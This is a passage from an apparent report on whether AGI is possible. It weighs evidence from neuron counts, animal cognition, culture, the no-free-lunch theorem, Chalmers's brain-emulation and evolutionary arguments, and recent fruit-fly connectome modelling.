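| Rodent brain of human size (predicted) | 1.5 kg | 12 billion | 2 billion |
| Primate brain of human size (predicted) | 1.5 kg | 93 billion | 25 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant (one animal) | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale (one animal) | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

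The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is somewhat uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that data from four brains show only that the average for men is between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study Goriely could find, from Lent's laboratory, gave an average of 67 billion for five elderly women, whose brains were also lighter. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, still defends the usual number. The dispute matters little here because neither average suggests that humans have more neurons than the primate rule predicts.

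The human brain can follow ordinary biological rules and still be an extreme case. Humans have far more cortical neurons than any other primate. Gorillas and orangutans have about 9 billion, and chimpanzees have 6 to 7 billion. In Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain "remarkable" but "not exceptional". *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that humans may have more neurons because their ancestors overcame an energy limit that still constrains the brains of other apes.

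Cell counts also leave out how the cells connect. *Of mice and men* reports that neurons in one layer of the human cortex have significantly more branches than the same type of neuron in mice, and that local inhibitory neurons make up 30% of cortical neurons in humans and 12% in mice. But a comparison with mice cannot show which of these features set humans apart from apes. *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* reports that neurons make up a similar share of the cells in humans and chimpanzees in the striatum, a region deep in the brain.

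None of this is much evidence about machines. Someone who thinks that general intelligence requires living neurons would also expect the human brain to follow the rules for primate brains, so the counts fit that view and the view that AGI is possible equally well. They do weaken the idea that the human brain is built on a different plan from other primate brains.

Even if evolution made humans by enlarging a primate brain, engineers may not be able to make an AGI by enlarging a chatbot. Enlarging a design helps only if it already has the right parts, and we can't learn from counting cells in animals whether today's artificial neural networks have them. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability could grow faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that it might even jump past some threshold, but this is a hypothesis about brains.

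### Children, apes and monkeys

In a 2007 study in *Science*, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. *The lemur baseline* lists the 16 tasks. Ten are about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward is, telling which of two quantities is larger, and using a tool. The other six are about dealing with others, such as learning a solution from a human demonstrator or understanding a person who points at a cup.

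On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, and the two ape species got between 33% and 36%. If humans just had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both. Herrmann and colleagues therefore argued that the results do not support general intelligence as the explanation, an argument that *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* also recounts. They proposed that children have a particular talent for learning from other people, through which they later gain their other abilities.

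The children had some advantages. The demonstrators and the people pointing were human, so the apes had to read another species' signals. Equal scores on the tasks about the physical world at age two and a half are also weak evidence about adults, since a child of that age can't yet do arithmetic.

Later results with the same tests do not fit a simple ranking of species by intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, macaques and baboons did about as well as the great apes overall. Lemurs did worse on the physical tasks but matched monkeys and apes on the social ones, and ravens, whose brains are tiny and built differently, scored much like apes. Perhaps ability does not follow the number of neurons very closely. Or perhaps the tests miss much of what separates a chimpanzee from a baboon, in which case they may also miss part of what separates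 a child from a chimpanzee. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* warns against calling large-brained primates uniformly "more intelligent".

More recent studies have found parts of supposedly human abilities in apes. In 2025 Melissa Berthet and colleagues reported in *Science* that wild bonobos combine calls so that one modifies the meaning of another, as an adjective modifies a noun. In the same journal that year, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported that chimpanzees choosing which box held food were more likely to switch to the other box when the new evidence for it was stronger than the evidence they already had. These findings narrow the gap between apes and humans, but they don't come close to showing that an ape could understand a paragraph of ordinary prose.

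### A gap in reasoning, or a store of culture

In a 2008 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that the gap between human and animal minds is large, and that Darwin was mistaken to call it a difference of degree. They accept that the human brain evolved from other brains, but they claim that only humans reason about the roles things play, while animals respond to how things look, sound and feel, including how alike two things are. A person can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, although a key looks nothing like a password.

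In one of their cases, pigeons and baboons learned to give one response to a screen of 16 identical pictures and another to a screen of 16 different ones. They could also do this with new pictures, so they seemed to understand "same" and "different". But when shown just two different pictures, they tended to respond as if the pictures were the same. Penn and colleagues explain that the animals were responding to the amount of variety. Sixteen different pictures have 4 bits of variety, because doubling 1 four times gives 16. Two different pictures have 1 bit, and identical pictures have 0. Since 1 is nearer to 0 than to 4, a pair of different pictures seemed "same" to the animals.

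Many of the researchers who commented on the article disagreed with it. Even if it is right and humans are special among animals, the prospects for AGI would be no worse. Penn and colleagues use the *physical symbol system* as their standard for human reasoning. This is the computer scientist Allen Newell's term for a system, such as a computer, that stores symbols and combines them by rules. On their account, humans differ from other animals by being more like computers, and the article closes with computer models of how the brain might carry out such reasoning.

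Another explanation attributes much of the difference to knowledge that humans pass on and add to over generations, rather than to individual brains. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The two men had normal human brains, but they ate nardoo, a fern that was a local staple, without knowing the whole procedure for making it safe.

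The dates fit this explanation. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (Klotz, 2026) puts the origin of *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago and the first archaeological signs of symbolic thought and complex toolmaking only about 77,000 years ago. Algebra and vaccines came much later. Brains may have changed over that time, but hardly enough in the last few centuries to account for modern science. Individuals also know less than they think. *Copernican revolutions of the mind* (Togelius, 2021) cites studies in which people greatly overestimated how well they understood zippers, bicycles and toilets.

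If much of human intelligence comes from culture, a machine trained on human writing has a large advantage, because it doesn't have to rediscover what people took thousands of years to learn. It also doesn't need the social skills that Herrmann and colleagues found in children, because engineers can give it the text directly. This is a better reason for optimism about AGI than any based on neuron counts.

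It is still only a partial reason. Much of what people teach each other is never written down, including a good deal of how to nurse a patient or run a laboratory. The people who built up the culture could also add to it, while a machine might absorb the whole written record and add little of its own. We therefore can't tell how capable the machine will become just from knowing where human ability came from. If Penn and colleagues are right that language and culture can't fully explain the gap, the machine would also need the right kind of reasoning, either learned from the text or built in by its designers.

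### Humans as specialists

Togelius begins from Copernicus and Darwin, as users of the anti-anthropocentric argument do, but goes on to argue that humans are not generally intelligent. No individual can do more than a tiny share of what humanity can do. Togelius does not know how to repair a jet engine, detect a black hole or dance a tango, and nobody lives long enough to learn everything. People feel more capable than they are because other people have designed airports and coffee shops to suit them.

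Unaided humans also can't do some tasks at any useful size, such as searching a database or finding the prime factors of a large number. A person who tried to carry out a computer's instructions one at a time would have to write down millions of arbitrary symbols, because no one can hold that many in memory. Togelius says a "human-plus-filing-cabinets system" would then be doing the computing, and the human would die before finishing most of the jobs. Togelius concludes that we know of no example of general intelligence, biological or otherwise, and have no good argument that one could exist.

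Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reach a similar view of humans in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, plays well compared with other people but badly by any other standard, because a programmer can now write a far better chess program without much difficulty. In their view, humans seem general only because we measure generality by what humans do.

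*Human ≠ AGI* quotes an older example of LeCun's about vision. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random but fixed order, all the information would still arrive. But LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points. On this account, the brain is specialised for worlds in which nearby things are related. Some simple neural networks lack this specialisation and would learn equally well from scrambled images.

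### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all methods do equally well when you average their performance over every possible problem of some kind, giving each problem equal weight.

An example with three lamps shows why. Each lamp is on or off, and you have to guess the third after seeing the first two. There are eight possible rows. If the first two lamps are on, the third is on in one possible row and off in another, so either guess is right in one of the two. The same is true for the other three settings of the first two lamps. Always guessing that the third lamp matches the second is therefore right in half of the eight rows, and so is always guessing that it differs.

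Wolpert and Macready proved a version for methods that search for good values of an unknown function *f*. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂,

Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

Here *m* is the number of different points the method has tried, *d* is the list of values it found there, and the sum runs over every possible function. The two methods are equally likely to produce any given list of values, averaged over all functions.

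The result depends on giving every problem equal weight. Most possible functions have no pattern, but the problems people care about do. If one switch controls all three lamps, guessing "same as the last lamp" is right every time. *Human ≠ AGI* quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who makes this point by describing our universe, with its particular laws, as a "specialized environment" whose problems are not a uniform sample of all problems. A procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so an AI could not use one to escape the theorem, although *Human ≠ AGI* suggests that it could.

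The theorem rules out a method that beats every other method on all problems, but a machine doesn't need such a method to match a human. The theorem also applies to brains, and humans still learn medicine, law and carpentry, so it can't be what prevents a machine from learning them.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument. Computing power is limited, and training a system on one task can make it worse at another, so they expect a system that does both protein folding and laundry to be worse at protein folding than a specialist. They may well be right, but a generalist can lose to a specialist program at every task and still match a person at all of them. Unaided humans are terrible at protein folding, for example, so matching them at it is easy.

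### General given unlimited time

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to LeCun's view in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the objection is that LeCun confuses general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis claims that brains are general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure that can be written as exact steps. Given enough time, memory and data, he argues, a brain could learn anything computable.

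Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time, memory or data to solve every possible problem. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, and argue that if brains were, people would still handle only "a tiny sliver" of the possible problems.

Arithmetic supports the view that human intelligence is not fully general. Suppose a panel has 60 switches, and a rule determines whether a bell rings for each setting of the panel. There are 2<sup>60</sup> settings, or about a billion billion. If the rule is arbitrary, learning it means remembering a separate answer for each setting, which would take about 144 million gigabytes. Nearly all the possible rules for even this small system are beyond any human or ordinary computer.

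But hardly anyone would want to learn an arbitrary rule. The rules people want to learn have short descriptions, such as "the bell rings if more than half the switches are up", and humans are good at finding such rules in many subjects. That seems to be most of what Hassabis means by "general". The two sides could agree on every fact about what people can learn and still disagree about whether to call human intelligence general.

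### Whether human level is a turning point

Others use the idea that humans are not special to argue against predictions about what comes after AGI. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh doubts that runaway growth would begin at the human level, but not that machines will pass that level. In 2016, Walsh expected them to do so in 30 or 40 years. Walsh adds that it is unclear which human sets the level, since people differ. Believers in the singularity reply that humans are special in one relevant way, because only humans can design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this assumes humans are clever enough to start the process.

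Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that human level is special because a human is equivalent to a universal computer, which he calls "a very special machine". The argument rests on the Church–Turing thesis, according to which the functions a person could compute by following rules, with unlimited time and paper, are exactly those a Turing machine can compute.

Universality is a real property, but much simpler systems have it too. The Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a few simple rules, is universal, and so is any home computer with enough memory. Neither has begun to redesign itself, so universality cannot be what would make human level a turning point. Yampolskiy raises a further doubt in his own earlier work, which the same paper quotes. Humans already have access to their own source code, their DNA, but do not understand how it produces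 their intelligence.

Three years later Yampolskiy wrote *Human ≠ AGI*, which argues that humans are not general. The two papers are consistent, because the first is about people with unlimited resources, who would be as general as anything can be, while the second is about what a person can learn efficiently in a lifetime, which is fairly narrow.

Modesty about humans also leads Klotz to question whether general intelligence is worth having, and so whether anyone should build it. Klotz argues that we judge species by standards such as technology, on which we are sure to win. If we judged by survival instead, horseshoe crabs would do well, having lasted more than 450 million years without anything like general intelligence. Klotz doesn't doubt that humans have general intelligence or that machines could have it.

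### What matters for matching humans

AGI, as defined here, only has to match humans. If humans are narrow, the target is narrow too, so LeCun's argument that humans are not general does not make AGI in this sense harder to reach. LeCun has said as much. *Human ≠ AGI* opens with his statement that there is no such thing as AGI, followed by "There may be such a thing as human-level AI."

The complaints that Goldfeder and colleagues make about existing definitions of AGI confirm this. They reject definitions that demand success in every computable environment as impossible to achieve. They also reject definitions based on matching humans, but here they object to the name, since they think it is inconsistent to call something general if it is limited to human tasks. They propose building "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead, a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans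 can do, as well as learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Such a system would have to be able to become an AGI in the sense used here, and they offer it as a feasible goal. But they expect it to need several kinds of model working together, so they are less optimistic about simply extending today's chatbots.

The research on animals and culture is more relevant to AGI, because it concerns what a machine would need to do human tasks. If human ability depends on a special form of reasoning, engineers have to reproduce it or find a substitute. If it depends mostly on accumulated knowledge, they already have much of that knowledge to work with.

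Togelius points out that "the tasks a human can do" could mean the tasks that one educated adult can do, or all the tasks that some human somewhere can do. Billions of people are examples of a single system that can do the former, but no one has ever had the skills of a surgeon, a jet mechanic, a physicist and every other specialist at once. Arguing from the human example to a machine that can do all of these jobs therefore requires a further premise, such as that engineers can copy a trained system and teach each copy a different trade.

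## What the existence of the brain shows

People who think AGI is possible often point to the human brain. They argue that because 1.5 kg of ordinary matter is already generally intelligent, matter can be generally intelligent. This is an *existence proof*, which shows that a kind of thing can exist by giving an actual example. People often confuse it with the anti-anthropocentric argument, but it depends on what brains are made of and the laws they obey, not on humans being typical. It would be just as strong if humans were the only intelligent beings in the universe.

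The argument from the brain's existence also avoids the selection effect in Balbi and Lingam's urn example, because even a sleeper who is woken when the first white ball is drawn learns that the urn held at least one. Likewise, the existence of the human brain shows that the laws of nature allow general intelligence, but not how often it arises.

Anyone who accepts that brains do the thinking should accept that much. But a brain is a living organ that grew inside an animal, and people would have to build an AGI, most likely out of computer chips. The argument needs further steps to get from one to the other.

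### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out those steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Defeaters are events or choices that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

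"Machine" here means only a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of the heart and the liver do. Chalmers gives two reasons for premise 2. The first is that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as we like, and a machine consists of such processes. The second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living things, with no limit in sight. Premise 3 is close to true by definition if we judge intelligence by behaviour, since a system that behaves roughly as a human does will then be about as intelligent as a human.

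Chalmers also argues from the fact that evolution produced intelligence, but he later gave that argument a secondary role.

### Who denies which premise

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can equal a human mind. He relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, one can construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Lucas reasoned that a person can see that the statement is true, so the person's mind cannot be a machine that follows those rules. A common reply is that the person can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody could be sure of that for rules as complicated as the ones a brain would follow.

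The physicist Roger Penrose also started from Gödel, and conjectured that mathematical insight depends on quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to the view that thinking consists of applying explicit rules to symbols. Both concluded that no computer could emulate human thought, which contradicts premise 2.

Chalmers thinks all three are wrong, but he argues that his conclusion would hold even if they were right, because an AI does not have to be a classical computer, or any kind of computer. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism. If the brain depends on special quantum processes, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same processes. Dreyfus allows that the brain may work through large numbers of simple connected units, and engineers can build systems like that too.

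Penrose's quantum device would be artificial, but it would not be a program that runs in today's data centres, and nobody knows how to build it. If Penrose were right, AGI could be physically possible while every current method was bound to fail. Chalmers could also no longer use physics to support premise 2, because a computer cannot simulate a process "as closely as we like" if no computer can calculate it. Engineers would have to rebuild that part of the brain instead.

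John Searle and Ned Block, also philosophers, deny premise 3. In 1980 Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using an instruction book to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers are good but the person understands none of them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In 1981 Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length. It would talk like a person by looking up what to say, and Block denied that it would be intelligent.

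Chalmers disagrees with both, but for this argument he sets the dispute aside by stipulating that intelligence means behaviour. A system whose outputs seemed brilliant would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. This report also defines AGI by behaviour. The stipulation leaves open whether an emulation would be conscious, but that is a different question from whether AGI is possible.

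The remaining objection is that premise 1 is false because something non-physical affects what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical. But he sees little evidence that non-physical processes help to guide behaviour in a way nobody could emulate, although he does not call the matter settled.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the article. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield rejected premises 1 and 2, and the AI researcher Francis Heylighen seemed to do the same, on the grounds that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely.

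Chalmers, in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, answered that if a body and a culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can give the AI a robot body and others to interact with, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. On the brain's complexity, he guessed that by the end of this century scientists would be able to simulate its cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allowed another century for whatever else inside neurons matters, and one more for the body and its environment. These "seat-of-the-pants estimates", as he called them, are about human progress and can't be derived from the fact that brains exist.

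### Can a computer simulate any physical thing?

Chalmers's reason from physics is a version of the *physical Church–Turing thesis*. The original Church–Turing thesis is about what a person could calculate by following rules, and people often cite it as proof that the mind is a computer. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, argues that the thesis gives that view no support. Claims about what physical objects can do need evidence from physics.

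Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, separate several such claims, two of which matter here:

- *The modest thesis:* a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system can compute.
- *The bold thesis:* a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system "to any specified degree of accuracy".

The modest thesis applies only to things that compute, so it applies to brains only if brains are computers. The bold thesis applies to storms, stars and brains, whether or not they compute. If it is true, a digital computer with enough memory and time could do approximately what a brain does, whatever the brain's cells consist of. That would answer a sceptic who thinks intelligent behaviour requires living tissue, which the principle of mediocrity does not do.

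The modest thesis is fairly well supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that every computer anyone has built computes only what a Turing machine can. Theorists have designed machines that would compute more. In one design, a computer runs forever near a huge rotating black hole, while an observer on a different path through space and time receives the result after a finite wait. But a machine that runs forever is certain to break down at some point, and the nearest suitable black hole is probably out of reach.

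The bold thesis is less secure, and randomness may refute it. Suppose that each second a detector records 1 if an atom in a radioactive sample decays and 0 if none does. If the detector could run forever and decay is truly random, the probability that any Turing machine could produce the same list is zero, because there are vastly more infinite lists than Turing machines. This hardly matters for emulating a brain, because no one's intelligence depends on a particular string of random events, and an engineer who needed randomness could connect a radioactive sample to the computer.

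Penrose's conjecture would weaken the argument more, because he holds that the brain does something useful that no computer can approximate. Copeland and Shagrir call the conjecture "highly controversial". They conclude that nobody knows whether any of the physical theses is true, though the known laws of physics mostly describe processes that a Turing machine can approximate.

Even if the bold thesis is true, it sets no limit on the memory or time a simulation might need. A human brain contains about 10<sup>26</sup> atoms, and just storing one byte for each, without simulating their movement, would take 100 trillion terabytes. Emulation is practical only if a much coarser description is enough, perhaps one that tracks neurons and their connections and ignores most of the chemistry. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether such a description is enough.

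### Whether a brain could come about in another way

Some critics reject the existence proof, objecting that a thing's existence proves only that it can arise the way it did. The fact that brains grow from embryos doesn't prove that anyone could grow one in a vat, let alone that software could do the same job.

This is a good objection to claims about what people can build. Neutron stars exist and obey the laws of physics, but that doesn't show that engineers could make one. The objection is weaker against claims about what is physically possible. As far as physicists know, what a piece of matter does next depends on its present state and surroundings, and its history matters only through the traces it has left. If someone could assemble an exact copy of a living person, atom by atom, the copy would be as intelligent as the original without having grown from an embryo. So a general intelligence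 with an artificial origin is physically possible, though it is uncertain how different from a brain it could be.

The same critics doubt that a computer could simulate a brain, given that nobody can perfectly simulate even a double pendulum. This is one rod hanging from the end of another, and when it swings hard its motion is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start soon become large ones. Copeland and Shagrir describe a simpler chaotic system, a particle that bounces between mirrors, in which any error doubles with each round. To predict the position after *k* rounds to within ½, an observer has to measure the starting position to within

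2<sup>−(*k*+1)</sup>

For 50 rounds, that is about one part in two million billion. Better instruments hardly help, because measuring a thousand times more precisely gains only ten more rounds.

The critics are right that nobody can predict exactly where a double pendulum will be after a long time, but a simulated one still swings and flips over the way double pendulums do. Even two real double pendulums end up moving differently when released from what looks like the same position.

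Chaos rules out predicting a person's exact future, but an AGI does not need to do that. A surgeon who has had an extra cup of coffee will move and speak slightly differently all day but will be just as capable a surgeon. An emulation of that surgeon would have to operate well, but it would not have to reproduce the original's exact movements.

Getting the right kind of behaviour may still be hard. A pendulum whose dimensions are slightly off swings much like any other, but a brain with the wrong balance between excitation and inhibition can have a seizure. A model therefore has to get some properties of the brain right, even if it can ignore others. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a stronger claim, separate from the one about chaos, that no mathematical model of such a system could be adequate.

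### How far emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines emulation more strictly than Chalmers does. It requires a *simulation* only to match a system's outputs, while an *emulation* must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer well, but if you ask about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

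Researchers begin by slicing a preserved brain very thinly, photographing the slices with an electron microscope, and tracing every neuron through the images. The resulting map of which neurons connect to which is called a *connectome*. The first, published in 1986, was of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. A complete wiring diagram is evidently not enough to simulate the worm fully. Forty years later, models of it reproduce some basic behaviours, but they cover only seconds at a time and leave out neuropeptides, a large class of chemical signals.

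Modelling has gone better with fruit flies. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from connectomes and trained the model's remaining settings on film clips until it could detect movement. The model then reproduced known properties of real fly neurons, such as a preference for motion in one direction. It did so only when the wiring was correct and each connection was correctly marked as exciting or inhibiting.

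Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, led work on a model of almost the whole fly brain, with more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and adjusted only one number, which set the strength of every connection. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and checked the predictions against experiments on real flies. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct.

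That is impressive for such a crude model, though these are two well-studied circuits and the simulated brain had no body. The result is also weaker evidence about humans than it might seem. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas in the mammalian cortex much depends on learning. Connectomes also leave out the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each neuron. A modeller can perhaps guess these for a fly's feeding reflex, but a person's knowledge of law or carpentry may depend on them.

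*See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presented a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It has 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of proofreading, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Because the map includes the nerve cord, modellers can now trace signals from the brain towards the muscles. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that within two days the graduate student Evan Smith had used GPT-6 Astra to put a simulated fly into the game Minecraft, and that other people soon had the connectome playing Doom and Super Mario 64.

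These demonstrations are weaker evidence than they look. Mineault, who writes that "we have not uploaded flies," examined those with available code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on one song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible learning program on top of the connectome produced the behavior.

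One hobby project does close the loop. Its maker describes in *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) how a webcam feeds the simulated eyes, the motor neurons drive a small walking machine, and the machine's motion sensors feed back into the fly's sense of balance. An ordinary gaming graphics card simulates 20 milliseconds of the fly's time in about 14 milliseconds. So computing power no longer prevents people from emulating a fly, but scientists still lack data on what each neuron does. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time.

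The gap between flies and humans is enormous:

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | About ten complete | Some basic behaviours, for seconds |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | Single circuits, such as one for eye movement |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 with nerve cord | Complete | Feeding and grooming circuits, motion vision |
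| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³, less than a millionth of the brain | Very simplified runs that test the hardware |

The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen steeply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Newer AI tools make far fewer tracing errors, so proofreading should cost less.

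Forecasts depend heavily on the size of the brain. The online overview of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons could be built within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human emulation "a matter of when, not if", and says it is probably a few decades away. The field has been too optimistic before. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union later put about €1 billion into a successor with related aims. Both projects produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals were harder than their planners had expected.

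### Which kind of "possible"

The existence proof strongly supports the claim that AGI is physically possible. Brains show that matter can be generally intelligent, and nothing in known physics makes this depend on how the matter came together. The support is slightly weaker if the AGI has to be a digital computer, because then the bold thesis, or at least the part that covers brains, must also be true. Penrose might be right that it is false, but little evidence supports him.

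The brain's existence is much weaker evidence that people can build AGI. People in 1900 had the same example and no idea how to copy it. Any better reason we have today to think that engineers could build an AGI by emulating a brain comes from the progress with worms and flies, the falling cost of connectomes and the growth in computing power. That is a respectable case, but it requires extrapolating from a fly's 166,700 neurons to a human's 86 billion, and from reflexes that depend mostly on wiring to skills that take people years to learn.

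The brain's existence is hardly evidence that current methods will reach AGI. Engineers train a chatbot to predict text and then to do tasks, without copying neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) stresses that modern AI has a fundamentally different design from the brain, despite the similar terminology. If researchers emulated a human brain, they would prove that AGI can be built, but they still wouldn't know whether training a larger chatbot could achieve it.

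## What evolution's success shows about difficulty

The human brain shows that matter can be generally intelligent, but not how hard it is to build something that is. Many people who expect AGI argue that natural selection produced human intelligence without planning or understanding, so engineers, who can do both, should be able to produce something as capable in far less time. If they are right, AGI is buildable as well as physically possible.

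### Moravec, Chalmers and the aeroplane

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way in 1976. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes him as saying that nature's several examples of intelligence should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects were flying long before people built aeroplanes.

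*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times more powerful, which was a thousand times the power Moravec thought necessary. On this view, researchers did not know what to program, and they could not learn it just from the fact that intelligent animals exist.

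The comparison with flight has some force, because people flew at around the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. The imagined doubter in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* was wrong to argue that, because evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, inventors might have to breed flying machines through many generations of crashes. But flight is a single case, and we remember it because it worked. Evolution also produced cells that build complete copies of themselves from simple chemicals, and engineers have had much more trouble matching those. Someone who relies on the comparison needs a reason to think intelligence is more like flying than like self-copying.

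Chalmers set the argument out in steps:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers supports premise 2 by arguing that evolution managed without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be faster. He also considers objections, such as that evolution may have needed a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To address them, he adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises and counts extraordinary luck as a kind of miracle. That makes premise 2 more plausible, but premise 1 now includes the claim that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, which is much harder to establish than the biological fact that human intelligence evolved.

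Chalmers was cautious about his own conclusion. He wrote that every path to AI had "proved surprisingly difficult to date", although many of the failed predictions had seemed reasonable at the time. He quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "A year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God".

### Copying the result or copying the method

Shulman and Bostrom found two arguments in what Moravec and Chalmers wrote. Both arguments assume that if evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was "non-hard", meaning roughly that such intelligence would evolve on most planets with life.

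According to the *argument from problem difficulty*, if intelligence was non-hard for evolution, it can't be extremely difficult for engineers, who will therefore probably build it before long. This depends on how good engineers are compared with evolution, and the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than evolution. The evolutionary argument also becomes unnecessary if engineers can solve problems that blind evolution could almost never solve, because they can then be expected to build AGI however hard it was to evolve.

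The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* is that engineers could copy evolution's method. A genetic algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, tests them, and makes altered copies of the ones that do best. If natural selection produced intelligence this way, a fast enough computer should be able to do the same. The argument also depends on the premise that such computers will exist before long, which we can assess with numerical estimates.

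### How much computing it would take

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power would be needed to simulate the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary past, at a speed that fits a billion years into one. They left out microbes, although there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> of them, because an engineer with an electricity supply doesn't have to evolve a metabolism. The estimate goes as follows:

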